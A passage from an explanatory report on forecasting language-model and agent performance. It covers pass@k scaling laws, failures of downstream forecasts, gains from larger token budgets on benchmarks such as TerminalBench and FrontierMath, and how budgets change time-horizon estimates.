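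The estimate is too high on average, because the tester always stops on a success. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.1%, the estimate averages about 0.7%. The error is proportionally larger for weaker models, which would make the fitted curve too flat. Waiting for at least two successes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias, except on tasks that reach the limit.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data and used those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of one with 2.4 billion. They assumed the success rate follows exp(−c × N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters. They fitted this curve to the average over all tasks in one version of the forecast, and to each task separately before averaging in the other. For tasks with too few successes, the second version also used the model's loss on the correct answer to help estimate the success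 rate.

| Test (model series) | Actual score | One curve for all tasks | One curve per task | Relative error, one curve per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the paper's abstract is the best of four results. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and trained on proportionally more data, so it used only about 2.6 times as much training compute. Still, the experiment shows that success rates too low for an ordinary test to measure can follow a regular trend.

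Some tasks did not follow this law. Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, performance improved increasingly faster than the law predicted as models grew, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where random guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to detect.

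### Laws for pass@k

With repeated attempts, a developer can forecast a whole curve for the larger model instead of a single score. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted this law separately for each number of attempts, k:

−log(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k) × C^(−α(k))

C is training compute, and E₀, C₀ and α are fitted. E₀ is the part that more training compute does not remove, C₀ sets the size of the rest, and α determines how fast the rest shrinks. The data came from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions saved partway through training, run on 128 problems from each of GSM8K and MATH.

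On GSM8K, E₀ fell from about 2 with one attempt to nearly zero with 100. The exponent α rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000, so pass@10,000 improves faster with training compute than pass@1. On MATH, α reached 0.58 with 10,000 attempts, but E₀ was still about 0.45.

Taken literally, an E₀ of 2 means that no amount of training compute could raise pass@1 on GSM8K above e^(−2), or 13.5%, but later models score far higher. Similarly, an E₀ of 0.45 would limit pass@10,000 on MATH to 64%, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98.4% in Brown and colleagues' tests. E₀ therefore describes how Pythia models improve with a particular kind of training, not a limit on what language models can do.

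Schaeffer and colleagues tested their forecasts by holding out the model that used the most compute and predicting its performance from the others. For k = 1 and k = 100, the forecasts became reliable once the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the held-out model's compute. For k = 10,000, it needed at least about a thirtieth. When all the models in the fit were below these thresholds, the fitted parameters were unstable.

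Even the reliable forecasts had a relative error of about 10% in −log(pass@k). An error of that size puts the forecast between 47% and 54% if the true pass rate is 50%, and between 3.7% and 6.8% if it is 5%.

A law with separate terms for parameters and training tokens fitted the existing models better than a law based on compute, but it did not clearly improve the forecasts. The compute law describes the best score possible at each level of compute, when the developer divides that compute ideally between a larger model and more data. A model with an unusual ratio of tokens to parameters will therefore score lower than the compute law predicts.

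A third law replaced compute with the probability that the model assigns to a reference solution for each problem. On GSM8K, the law's fitted parameters stayed stable even when the models in the fit had about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, the exponent was stable over only about two orders of magnitude. The law's forecasts were no more accurate overall. To use this law, a developer would have to forecast the new model's probabilities before forecasting its pass rate.

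All of this evidence comes from one family of fairly weak models. Yona and colleagues' results suggest that these models' successes on MATH at high k may largely be lucky guesses.

### Joining training and repeated attempts in one law

A separate fit for every k cannot predict values of k that the developer did not measure. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a single formula for any combination of training compute and attempts:

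log(−log(pass@k)) = a + b × log C + c × log k + d × log C × log k

The last term allows extra attempts to help some models more than others. On HumanEval, the curve in k became steeper as training compute rose, which is consistent with the rising exponents of the Pythia models. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs below 6 × 10²¹ operations with up to 32 attempts. The formula's average error on the remaining data, which had more compute or more attempts, was 2.8 percentage points.

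Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, split training compute into parameters N and training tokens D. Their first law adds a term for k to a standard formula for loss:

expected −log(pass@k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here the expectation averages the logarithm over tasks, as in OpenAI's forecast. The law is simple, but it implies that going from one attempt to 100 lowers this average by the same amount for every model. That is hard to reconcile with Krajewski and colleagues' finding that the benefit of more attempts depends on training compute.

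Their second law predicts pass@k directly. Computing pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k from a forecast of the average single-attempt accuracy p would overstate it, as Bay and Yearick proved, because the formula treats every task as equally hard.

Roberts and colleagues therefore forecast a distribution of success rates. They use a Beta distribution with mean μ and a second parameter ν, which is larger when the tasks are closer together in difficulty. Both depend on the loss, which in turn depends on N and D:

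μ = θ₂ / (1 + exp(θ₁ × (loss − θ₀)))

ν = exp(θ₃ + θ₄ × loss)

The θs are constants fitted to the smaller models. The Beta distribution has parameters μν and (1 − μ)ν, and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution. If the forecast is μ = 10% and ν = 5, the distribution is Beta(0.5, 4.5), and pass@100 is 79.8%. With the same mean and ν = 50, pass@100 is 99.7%, so a forecast of average accuracy alone isn't enough to predict pass@100.

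The law is meant to help developers choose what model to train. One attempt takes roughly 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so a model with a tenth of the parameters can make ten times as many attempts with the same compute. Roberts and colleagues conclude that a developer who expects to use many attempts should train a smaller model on far more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. In one comparison with fixed training and inference budgets, their best small model, with 37 million parameters, reached a pass@k of 49.9% on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. The best conventionally trained model, with 455 million parameters, reached 27.3%.

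They also fitted both laws to 85 conventionally trained models and used them to forecast 21 models trained on much more data for their size. The relative error was 2.8% for the first law and 8.4% for the second. This tests forecasts of longer training rather than of larger models, and every model had fewer than a billion parameters.

### Forecasts that fail, and some that hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against such forecasts. It re-examines 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which had found that the average error over many tasks was predictable but left forecasts of individual tasks to future work. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved in the smooth way that the usual scaling law requires. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell,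 jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify.

The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores followed a clear trend in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models' losses were too similar.

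Krajewski and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion a few months later. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted −log(accuracy) = A × C^(−α) to each of 12 popular benchmarks. For held-out models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those in the fit, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. They also compared this direct method with two-step methods, which forecast the loss first and then convert it into accuracy. The direct method was off by 1.5 points on average and the two-step methods by more than 4, which they attribute to errors in the first step growing in the second.

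The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the recipe and the data, left out results within five points of chance, and extrapolated over a fairly short range. When they trained on a different dataset with little code or mathematics, scores on code and mathematics tests stayed near chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks, including many on which small models barely beat guessing. A developer cannot assume that a new task will behave like the 12 benchmarks, or treat 39% as the success rate of carefully designed tests.

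Poor training of the small models can also hide a trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying different numbers of training settings, such as learning rates, at each size. When they used the best of 4 settings at each size, no law was visible. With the best of 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with the best of 256, it forecast the loss of larger models accurately. Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tries only a few settings at every size, the small models will probably look worse than they should, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

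### Changes after pretraining

The laws above mostly describe base models, which are trained only to predict text. Before release, developers train them further to follow instructions and reason, and this post-training may differ between the small models and the large one.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured how much difference post-training makes, using about 7,000 models. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. Base models already came close to this score on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge. They fell far below it on difficult mathematics and on following instructions, so a forecast based on base models would miss much of what the post-trained model could do.

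Post-training methods also improve over time. Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising over time at the same pretraining compute. The checks covered only the range of compute that the two periods shared, so they don't show whether the boundary extends to larger models.

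Changing a model's post-training can affect pass@1 and pass@k differently, as Decugis and colleagues found with reinforcement learning. Evidence across architectures is also limited. Krajewski and colleagues tested one standard design and warn that the exponents may differ for others, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

### Choosing metrics and tasks

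A developer can avoid many of these failures by choosing the test with the forecast in mind.

1. Keep everything except scale the same. The small models need the same data mixture, architecture and ratio of tokens to parameters as the planned one, and each size needs proper tuning. If the forecast is for the finished product, they also need the same post-training. The token budget, temperature, verifier and values of k should not change between models.

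2. Prefer tasks with an automatic check and answers that are hard to guess. If only a multiple-choice test is available, record the log-probability of every option as well as the score. Rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, as Yona and colleagues do for coverage, and leave out models that barely beat chance.

3. Make enough attempts to measure the weakest models. Ten successes on a task give a standard error of about a third of the success rate, and at a rate of 0.1% that takes about 10,000 attempts. List the tasks that small models never solve separately, because the forecast does not cover them.

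4. Where so many attempts would cost too much, measure how well each model predicts an expert's solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, did this with statistics such as how often the model's first choice for the next token matches the expert's. Within a training run, these forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of forecasts from loss or compute. The developer still needs some real scores to convert the statistic into a success rate.

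5. Group the tasks by difficulty and plot log(−log(pass@k)) against log C for each group. A straight line supports the power law without a floor. If a group bends or reverses, fit it separately or leave it out of the forecast, since a smooth benchmark average can hide it.

6. Backtest over the same distance as the real forecast. If the largest small model has a hundredth of the target's compute, hide it and predict it from models with no more than a ten-thousandth. A successful forecast over a factor of three says little about a factor of 100. If the error is too large to be useful, train another model closer to the target.

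7. Write down the forecast and its error range before testing the new model, including the tasks that it leaves out. Otherwise it is too easy to drop the groups that turned out badly and report the ones that fitted.

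## Measuring agents at larger token budgets

An agent can use extra compute to keep working on the same attempt instead of starting new ones. The formulas for repeated attempts do not cover this case, so testers have to measure long runs directly.

### Why a long run is not a set of short ones

During a long run, an agent issues a command, reads the error message, edits its program and tries again. Its chance of success changes as it works, unlike across independent attempts. That chance may be zero at the start, rise as the agent gathers information, and fall if it gets stuck.

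Suppose a task has three steps that an agent must complete in order, and each million tokens gives it a 50% chance of completing the next one. A run of 10 million tokens then succeeds 94.5% of the time. Ten runs of 1 million tokens use the same compute but never succeed, because each run can complete at most one step.

In a long run, an early mistake, such as misreading the task, can spoil everything that follows, whereas a new attempt starts over. Each turn, the model also rereads the record of earlier ones, which uses up tokens quickly. If the record is 100,000 tokens long, a budget of 10 million tokens allows only about 100 turns.

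### One protocol for seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gain from longer runs, using the same harness and rules across benchmarks. In their main experiment, three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) attempted five benchmarks. The study also reused earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, with ten models on one and five on the other, bringing the total to 12 models.

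| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Token budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Completes jobs through a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes the code of real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Responds to difficult medical queries | 100 | 10 million |
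| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Solves narrow cybersecurity exercises | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Works through the 32-step network attack | 1 | 100 million |

The harness is a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. When the record of a run passes 130,000 tokens, the harness replaces older turns with a summary, which is called context compaction. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the models could only think and answer, without tools.

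A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. To stop it from repeating the same answer, a second model compared the submissions and ended the run after three in a row that meant the same thing. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with this many submissions could try every option.

In the main experiment, each model ran ten times on each task. In five runs, it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, what score it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the run. In the other five, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The cybersecurity data contain five runs per task, all with feedback on whether the model had succeeded.

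### The curve and its end slope

For each run, McFadyen and colleagues record the final credited score, s, and the number of tokens, κ, at which the run first reached it. On most benchmarks, s is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. On HealthBench, s is the highest score of any submission. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 if κ > t

The capability curve is the average of S(t) over all runs. Suppose that, of five runs at a task, three first succeed after 0.4, 1.5 and 6 million tokens, and two never succeed. The curve is then 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 10 million. Using the same runs to score smaller budgets assumes that a model told to stop sooner would have worked in the same way.

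To judge whether a curve is still rising where the test stops, they compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

end slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

The end slope is the gain over the last doubling of tokens divided by log₁₀(2), or 0.301, which converts it to percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve that ends by rising from 61% at 5 million tokens to 62% at 10 million has an end slope of 3.3. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when the end slope is below 1, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

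All ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks were above this threshold at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench were above it at 10 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones mostly kept improving. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

An end slope of 1 is a very low threshold for samples of this size. With 12 FrontierMath tasks and five runs at each, one success in the second half of the budget raises the score by 1.7 points and gives an end slope of 5.5. On the pass-or-fail benchmarks with 71 to 100 tasks, two late successes are enough. So for any single model, an end slope above 1 is weak evidence of further gains. The agreement among all ten models on one benchmark and all six on another is stronger evidence.

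### Gains beyond the usual budgets

To find out what standard tests miss, McFadyen and colleagues compared their results with scores at the token budgets other evaluators typically use. Those budgets were hard to establish because 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit. TerminalBench limits time and SWE-Bench Pro limits turns, so for these two benchmarks they counted how many tokens their own runs had used by that limit.

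The table gives the average gain across models. The last column shows this gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
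| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because its budget rose by only 37%, so it looks almost saturated in the fourth column but not in the fifth. Its typical budget of 7.3 million tokens also corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. HealthBench, by contrast, gained almost nothing from 625 times as many tokens. Models vary widely around these averages, with a spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam.

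AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports larger figures, which are easy to confuse with these. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, though Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million. The software comparison starts far below the typical budgets in the table, so it includes gains that a generous standard test would already capture. The percentages are probably relative increases, not percentage points. Humanity's Last Exam gained only 11.9 points over a much wider range of budgets, and this kind of curve cannot fall as the budget grows, so the exam could hardly have gained 22 points between 1 million and 5 million.

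On the capture-the-flag tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that on The Last Ones, which gives credit for each step, the average number of completed steps rose log-linearly with the token budget, increasing by up to 59% from 10 million to 100 million tokens. For a model that averages 10 steps at 10 million tokens, a 59% increase would mean about 1.8 more steps with each doubling of the budget.

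In the later data from McFadyen and colleagues, three of the five models on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens, and the other two had levelled off. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score, apparently because it could not complete any more steps. The newest, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested, levelled off near the top score, with few steps left to complete.

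### Resubmission and feedback

Longer runs raise scores partly because the agent can submit more than one answer. The table shows how much the score rose from the first submission to the best one, and how many submissions it took to reach 90% of that increase.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions needed without feedback | Submissions needed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
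| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 12 | 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 | 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 | 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |

Feedback raised the final success rate by a statistically significant amount only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, it seems to help mostly by making the model keep looking. A model that learns its answer is wrong tries another, while a model without feedback tends to stick with its current answer.

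How much of this gain would carry over to practice depends on who would supply the feedback. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic for tasks that already have an automatic check, such as code and formal proofs. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score with feedback is closer to coverage than to the accuracy a user would get.

The curves have a similar bias even without feedback, because each run is scored by its best submission so far. If a model finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one, the run still counts as a success. The curves therefore cannot fall, although McFadyen and colleagues cite other work in which longer runs made results worse.

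They checked how much this matters by scoring the runs without feedback on the first or last submission instead of the best. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept a correct answer once they found it. That can be true only for the last submission, since the best submission on SWE-Bench Pro beats the first by 12.7 points. In a small pilot, a language model that picked one answer from each run recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

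The rule against repeated answers also affects the curves, because once a run ends, its score stays constant at all larger budgets. Without feedback, the rule ended between 92% and 100% of runs on every benchmark in the main experiment except TerminalBench, where it ended 66%. The remaining runs used up their tokens. HealthBench's flat curve out to 10 million tokens therefore reflects models repeating themselves long before they had used that many, and is not evidence that 10 million tokens of medical reasoning are useless. A different harness, such as one that asked the model to look for errors in its answer, might keep models working for longer.

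Grading may also introduce errors. GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, graded the answers on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and each additional submission raises the chance that it accepts a wrong answer.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve for several reasons, and they have different consequences for a forecast. McFadyen and colleagues separate three:

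- Reach is the share of tasks that a model unlocks, which means solving them in at least two independent runs. Requiring two runs excludes most lucky successes.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks it has unlocked.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve an unlocked task.

In the invented example below, two models make five runs at each of three tasks.

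| Task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 successes | 5 successes |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The older model has unlocked one task and the newer one all three. The newer model succeeds in 11 of 15 runs, compared with 6 for the older model. Yet its reliability is 73%, while the older model's is 100%, because its figure also includes the two harder tasks it unlocked. Efficiency comparisons have the same problem, since harder tasks usually take more tokens.

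McFadyen and colleagues therefore adjusted for difficulty, using each task's median success rate across models. They also repeated the efficiency analysis on the tasks that every model had unlocked and got much the same result. The comparison covers the five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag tasks.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks. Reach increased most on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. On those two and TerminalBench, the increase came mostly from harder tasks. Reliability rose on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, which had the largest gains beyond typical budgets.

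If newer models had only become more efficient, their curves would have the same shape as the old ones but be shifted to the left. A model that was twice as efficient would need 5 million tokens to reach the score its predecessor reached at 10 million, and a forecaster could reuse the old curve after measuring the shift. But a model with greater reach also solves tasks that the older model failed at every budget, and the old curve doesn't show how many tokens those tasks need.

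Average scores also don't show where newer models do worse than their predecessors. AISI reports that this happens on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### One deep run or ten shallow ones

A tester with 10 million tokens for a FrontierMath problem can give the model one run of 10 million tokens or ten runs of 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared such choices by reanalysing existing runs, counting a split budget as successful if any of its runs succeeded.

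| Benchmark | Total tokens per task | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

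At the full budget, ten runs did better on average on all four benchmarks, but by very different amounts. A model needs only a few thousand tokens to answer a medical question, so ten short runs give it ten full attempts. On the other three benchmarks, the model works with tools in an environment that keeps its changes, and one-tenth of the budget often isn't enough to finish the task.

The three-step task shows why splitting helps only at larger budgets. Suppose half of all runs make an early mistake they can't recover from, and the other half proceed as before.

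| Total tokens | One run | Two runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 47% | 44% | 0% |
| 20 million | 50% | 72% | 0% |
| 100 million | 50% | 75% | 99.8% |

A single run succeeds at most 50% of the time, however long it is, because half of runs are bound to fail from the start. Starting new runs removes this limit, but only if each is long enough to complete all three steps.

The newest models gained less from splitting a token budget into several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, and so did Claude Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. These models seem better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes, which makes starting over less useful. They also solve more tasks in a single run, so fewer tasks remain for extra runs to solve.

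The trend is clearest on TerminalBench, where the rank correlation between release date and the gain from splitting is −0.73. There are six models and no ties, so the newer model gained less in 13 of the 15 pairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, the correlation is −0.33. The newer model gained less in 10 of the 15 pairs, which could easily be chance.

The FrontierMath result needs particular caution. The average gain of 2.8 points equals about two of the 72 combinations of model and task. An unbiased estimate of pass@10 would need all ten runs of each task, including the five with feedback, so it would be either 0 or 1 for each task. The 12 problems are also public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

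These comparisons all use one harness. McFadyen and colleagues did not try methods that combine long and parallel runs, such as copying a promising run halfway through and continuing it in several directions. They describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what more compute can achieve.

### How the budget changes time horizons

Testers often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the measure widely known. The usual method gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

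success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β). If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks.

AISI counts a run as successful at a given token budget only if the model solved the task within that budget. For example, a run that needed 12 million tokens counts as a success at 50 million and a failure at 2.5 million. AISI used the resulting success rates to estimate 80% horizons on its narrow cybersecurity tasks.

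| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

A budget 20 times as large made the horizons six to seven times as long. If the relationship is a power law, each doubling of the budget lengthens the horizon by about half. Two budgets are too few to test this, and any horizon given for a budget above 50 million tokens would be a forecast.

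The budget affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed on each of 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Token use rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, with considerable variation between tasks. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This rule rises much faster than the fit, because it implies that a week-long task needs about a thousand times as many tokens as a one-hour task, while even an exponent of 1 implies only 40 times as many for a 40-hour week.

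If tokens were the only limit, the exponents would imply that a budget 20 times as large could make horizons 20 to about 70 times as long. Horizons grew only six- or sevenfold, which suggests that the models could not solve many long tasks for other reasons, or could not solve them reliably enough to reach 80%.

A fixed budget can also distort estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI had previously estimated that cybersecurity horizons doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If that increase applied to the earlier estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and horizons would grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold, with the same models and tasks.

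### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Larger budgets create a different problem when models can solve nearly every task in the test. The curve then flattens because few tasks are left to solve, and a tester could mistake this for a limit of the model.

Time horizons become unreliable at the same point. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of 8-hour tasks, and the test contains few longer ones. Under the logistic formula, its 50% horizon is 152 hours if β is 1 and 35 hours if β is 2. With so few failures, it is hard to tell which value of β is right.

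By early 2026, METR's software test had too few very long tasks to measure recent models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For many of the very long tasks, METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models.

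The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same holds for cybersecurity, which Fithian did not study, a larger budget could greatly lengthen a short horizon with little gain in ability.

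The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through METR's calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. AISI's budget effect is larger than any of these changes and, unlike them, also changed the trend, although AISI measured it on different tasks.

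METR responded to saturation by adding harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update from November 2026 based on public models, and its full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones and some are more open-ended. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They found none of them useful, although recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year.

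Longer tasks need larger token budgets before a failure suggests that the model can't do them. If AISI's exponents hold at greater lengths, tasks ten times as long need five to ten times as many tokens per run. Open-ended tasks are harder to measure this way because plotting a score at every budget requires a check that can grade each submission during the run, and METR's researchers can't read hundreds of test designs from every run.

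## Forecasting expensive agent runs from cheaper ones

In July 2026, AISI asked whether testers can estimate an agent's performance at a high token budget from cheaper runs, and said it was developing methods to do so. By late November, AISI had released a tool that reduces the number of runs, but its blog listed no method for forecasting longer ones. Forecasters have only partial methods, and the data from cheap runs often fits several very different forecasts.

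### Two curves through the same points

In an invented example, an agent solves 20% of a benchmark's tasks within 1 million tokens, 29% within 3 million and 38% within 10 million. With t as the budget in millions of tokens, a log-linear forecast is

score = 20% + 18% × log₁₀ t

An S-curve that levels off at 50% fits just as well:

score = 50% / (1 + e^(0.405 − 1.558 × log₁₀ t))

So does an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, if the benchmark is small enough for an error of a point or two.

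| Token budget | Straight line | S-curve, 50% ceiling | S-curve, 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 million | 28.6% | 29.2% | 27.7% |
| 10 million | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 30 million | 46.6% | 43.5% | 48.5% |
| 100 million | 56% | 46.9% | 60.0% |
| 1 billion | 74% | 49.3% | 78.7% |

The tester can let the unfinished runs continue to see whether the line or the lower S-curve predicts better. By 30 million tokens, the line predicts new successes on 8.6% of all tasks and the S-curve on 5.5%. With one run per task, it takes about 320 tasks for this gap to reach twice its standard error. By 100 million tokens, the predictions are 18% and 8.9%, and about 70 tasks are enough. Since 62% of tasks are unsolved at 10 million tokens, either test uses at most about 4 billion extra tokens. Stopping at 30 million therefore saves no tokens, and continuing to 100 million also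 measures the score there directly.

Past results give some support to both shapes. AISI's log-linear trend on cybersecurity tasks supports the line, although AISI warns that its curves and plateaus could shift with larger samples. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. It also found that the largest useful budget grew over time, so a ceiling taken from an older model will probably be too low for a newer one.

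Even models tested at the same time can level off at very different points. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), agents had three hours for each command-line task. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 tasks, 34 of them in the first hour, whereas half of the tasks Hunyuan hy4 solved took it more than two hours. A one-hour test would have ranked hy4 ninth instead of fourth. hy4 took longer partly because it responded slowly. It needed a median of only 58 steps to solve a task, but it completed fewer than 80 steps in three hours. A forecast of what more tokens would do should therefore use a curve plotted against tokens, not time.

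### Forecasting from task length

A benchmark average ignores the fact that long tasks usually need more tokens. If the forecaster knows how long each task takes a skilled person, they can estimate the tokens it needs with

log₁₀(tokens needed) = a + b × log₁₀(human hours) + error

The researchers fit a, b and the spread of the errors to the runs with smaller budgets, then calculate how many more tasks the agent could complete with a larger budget.

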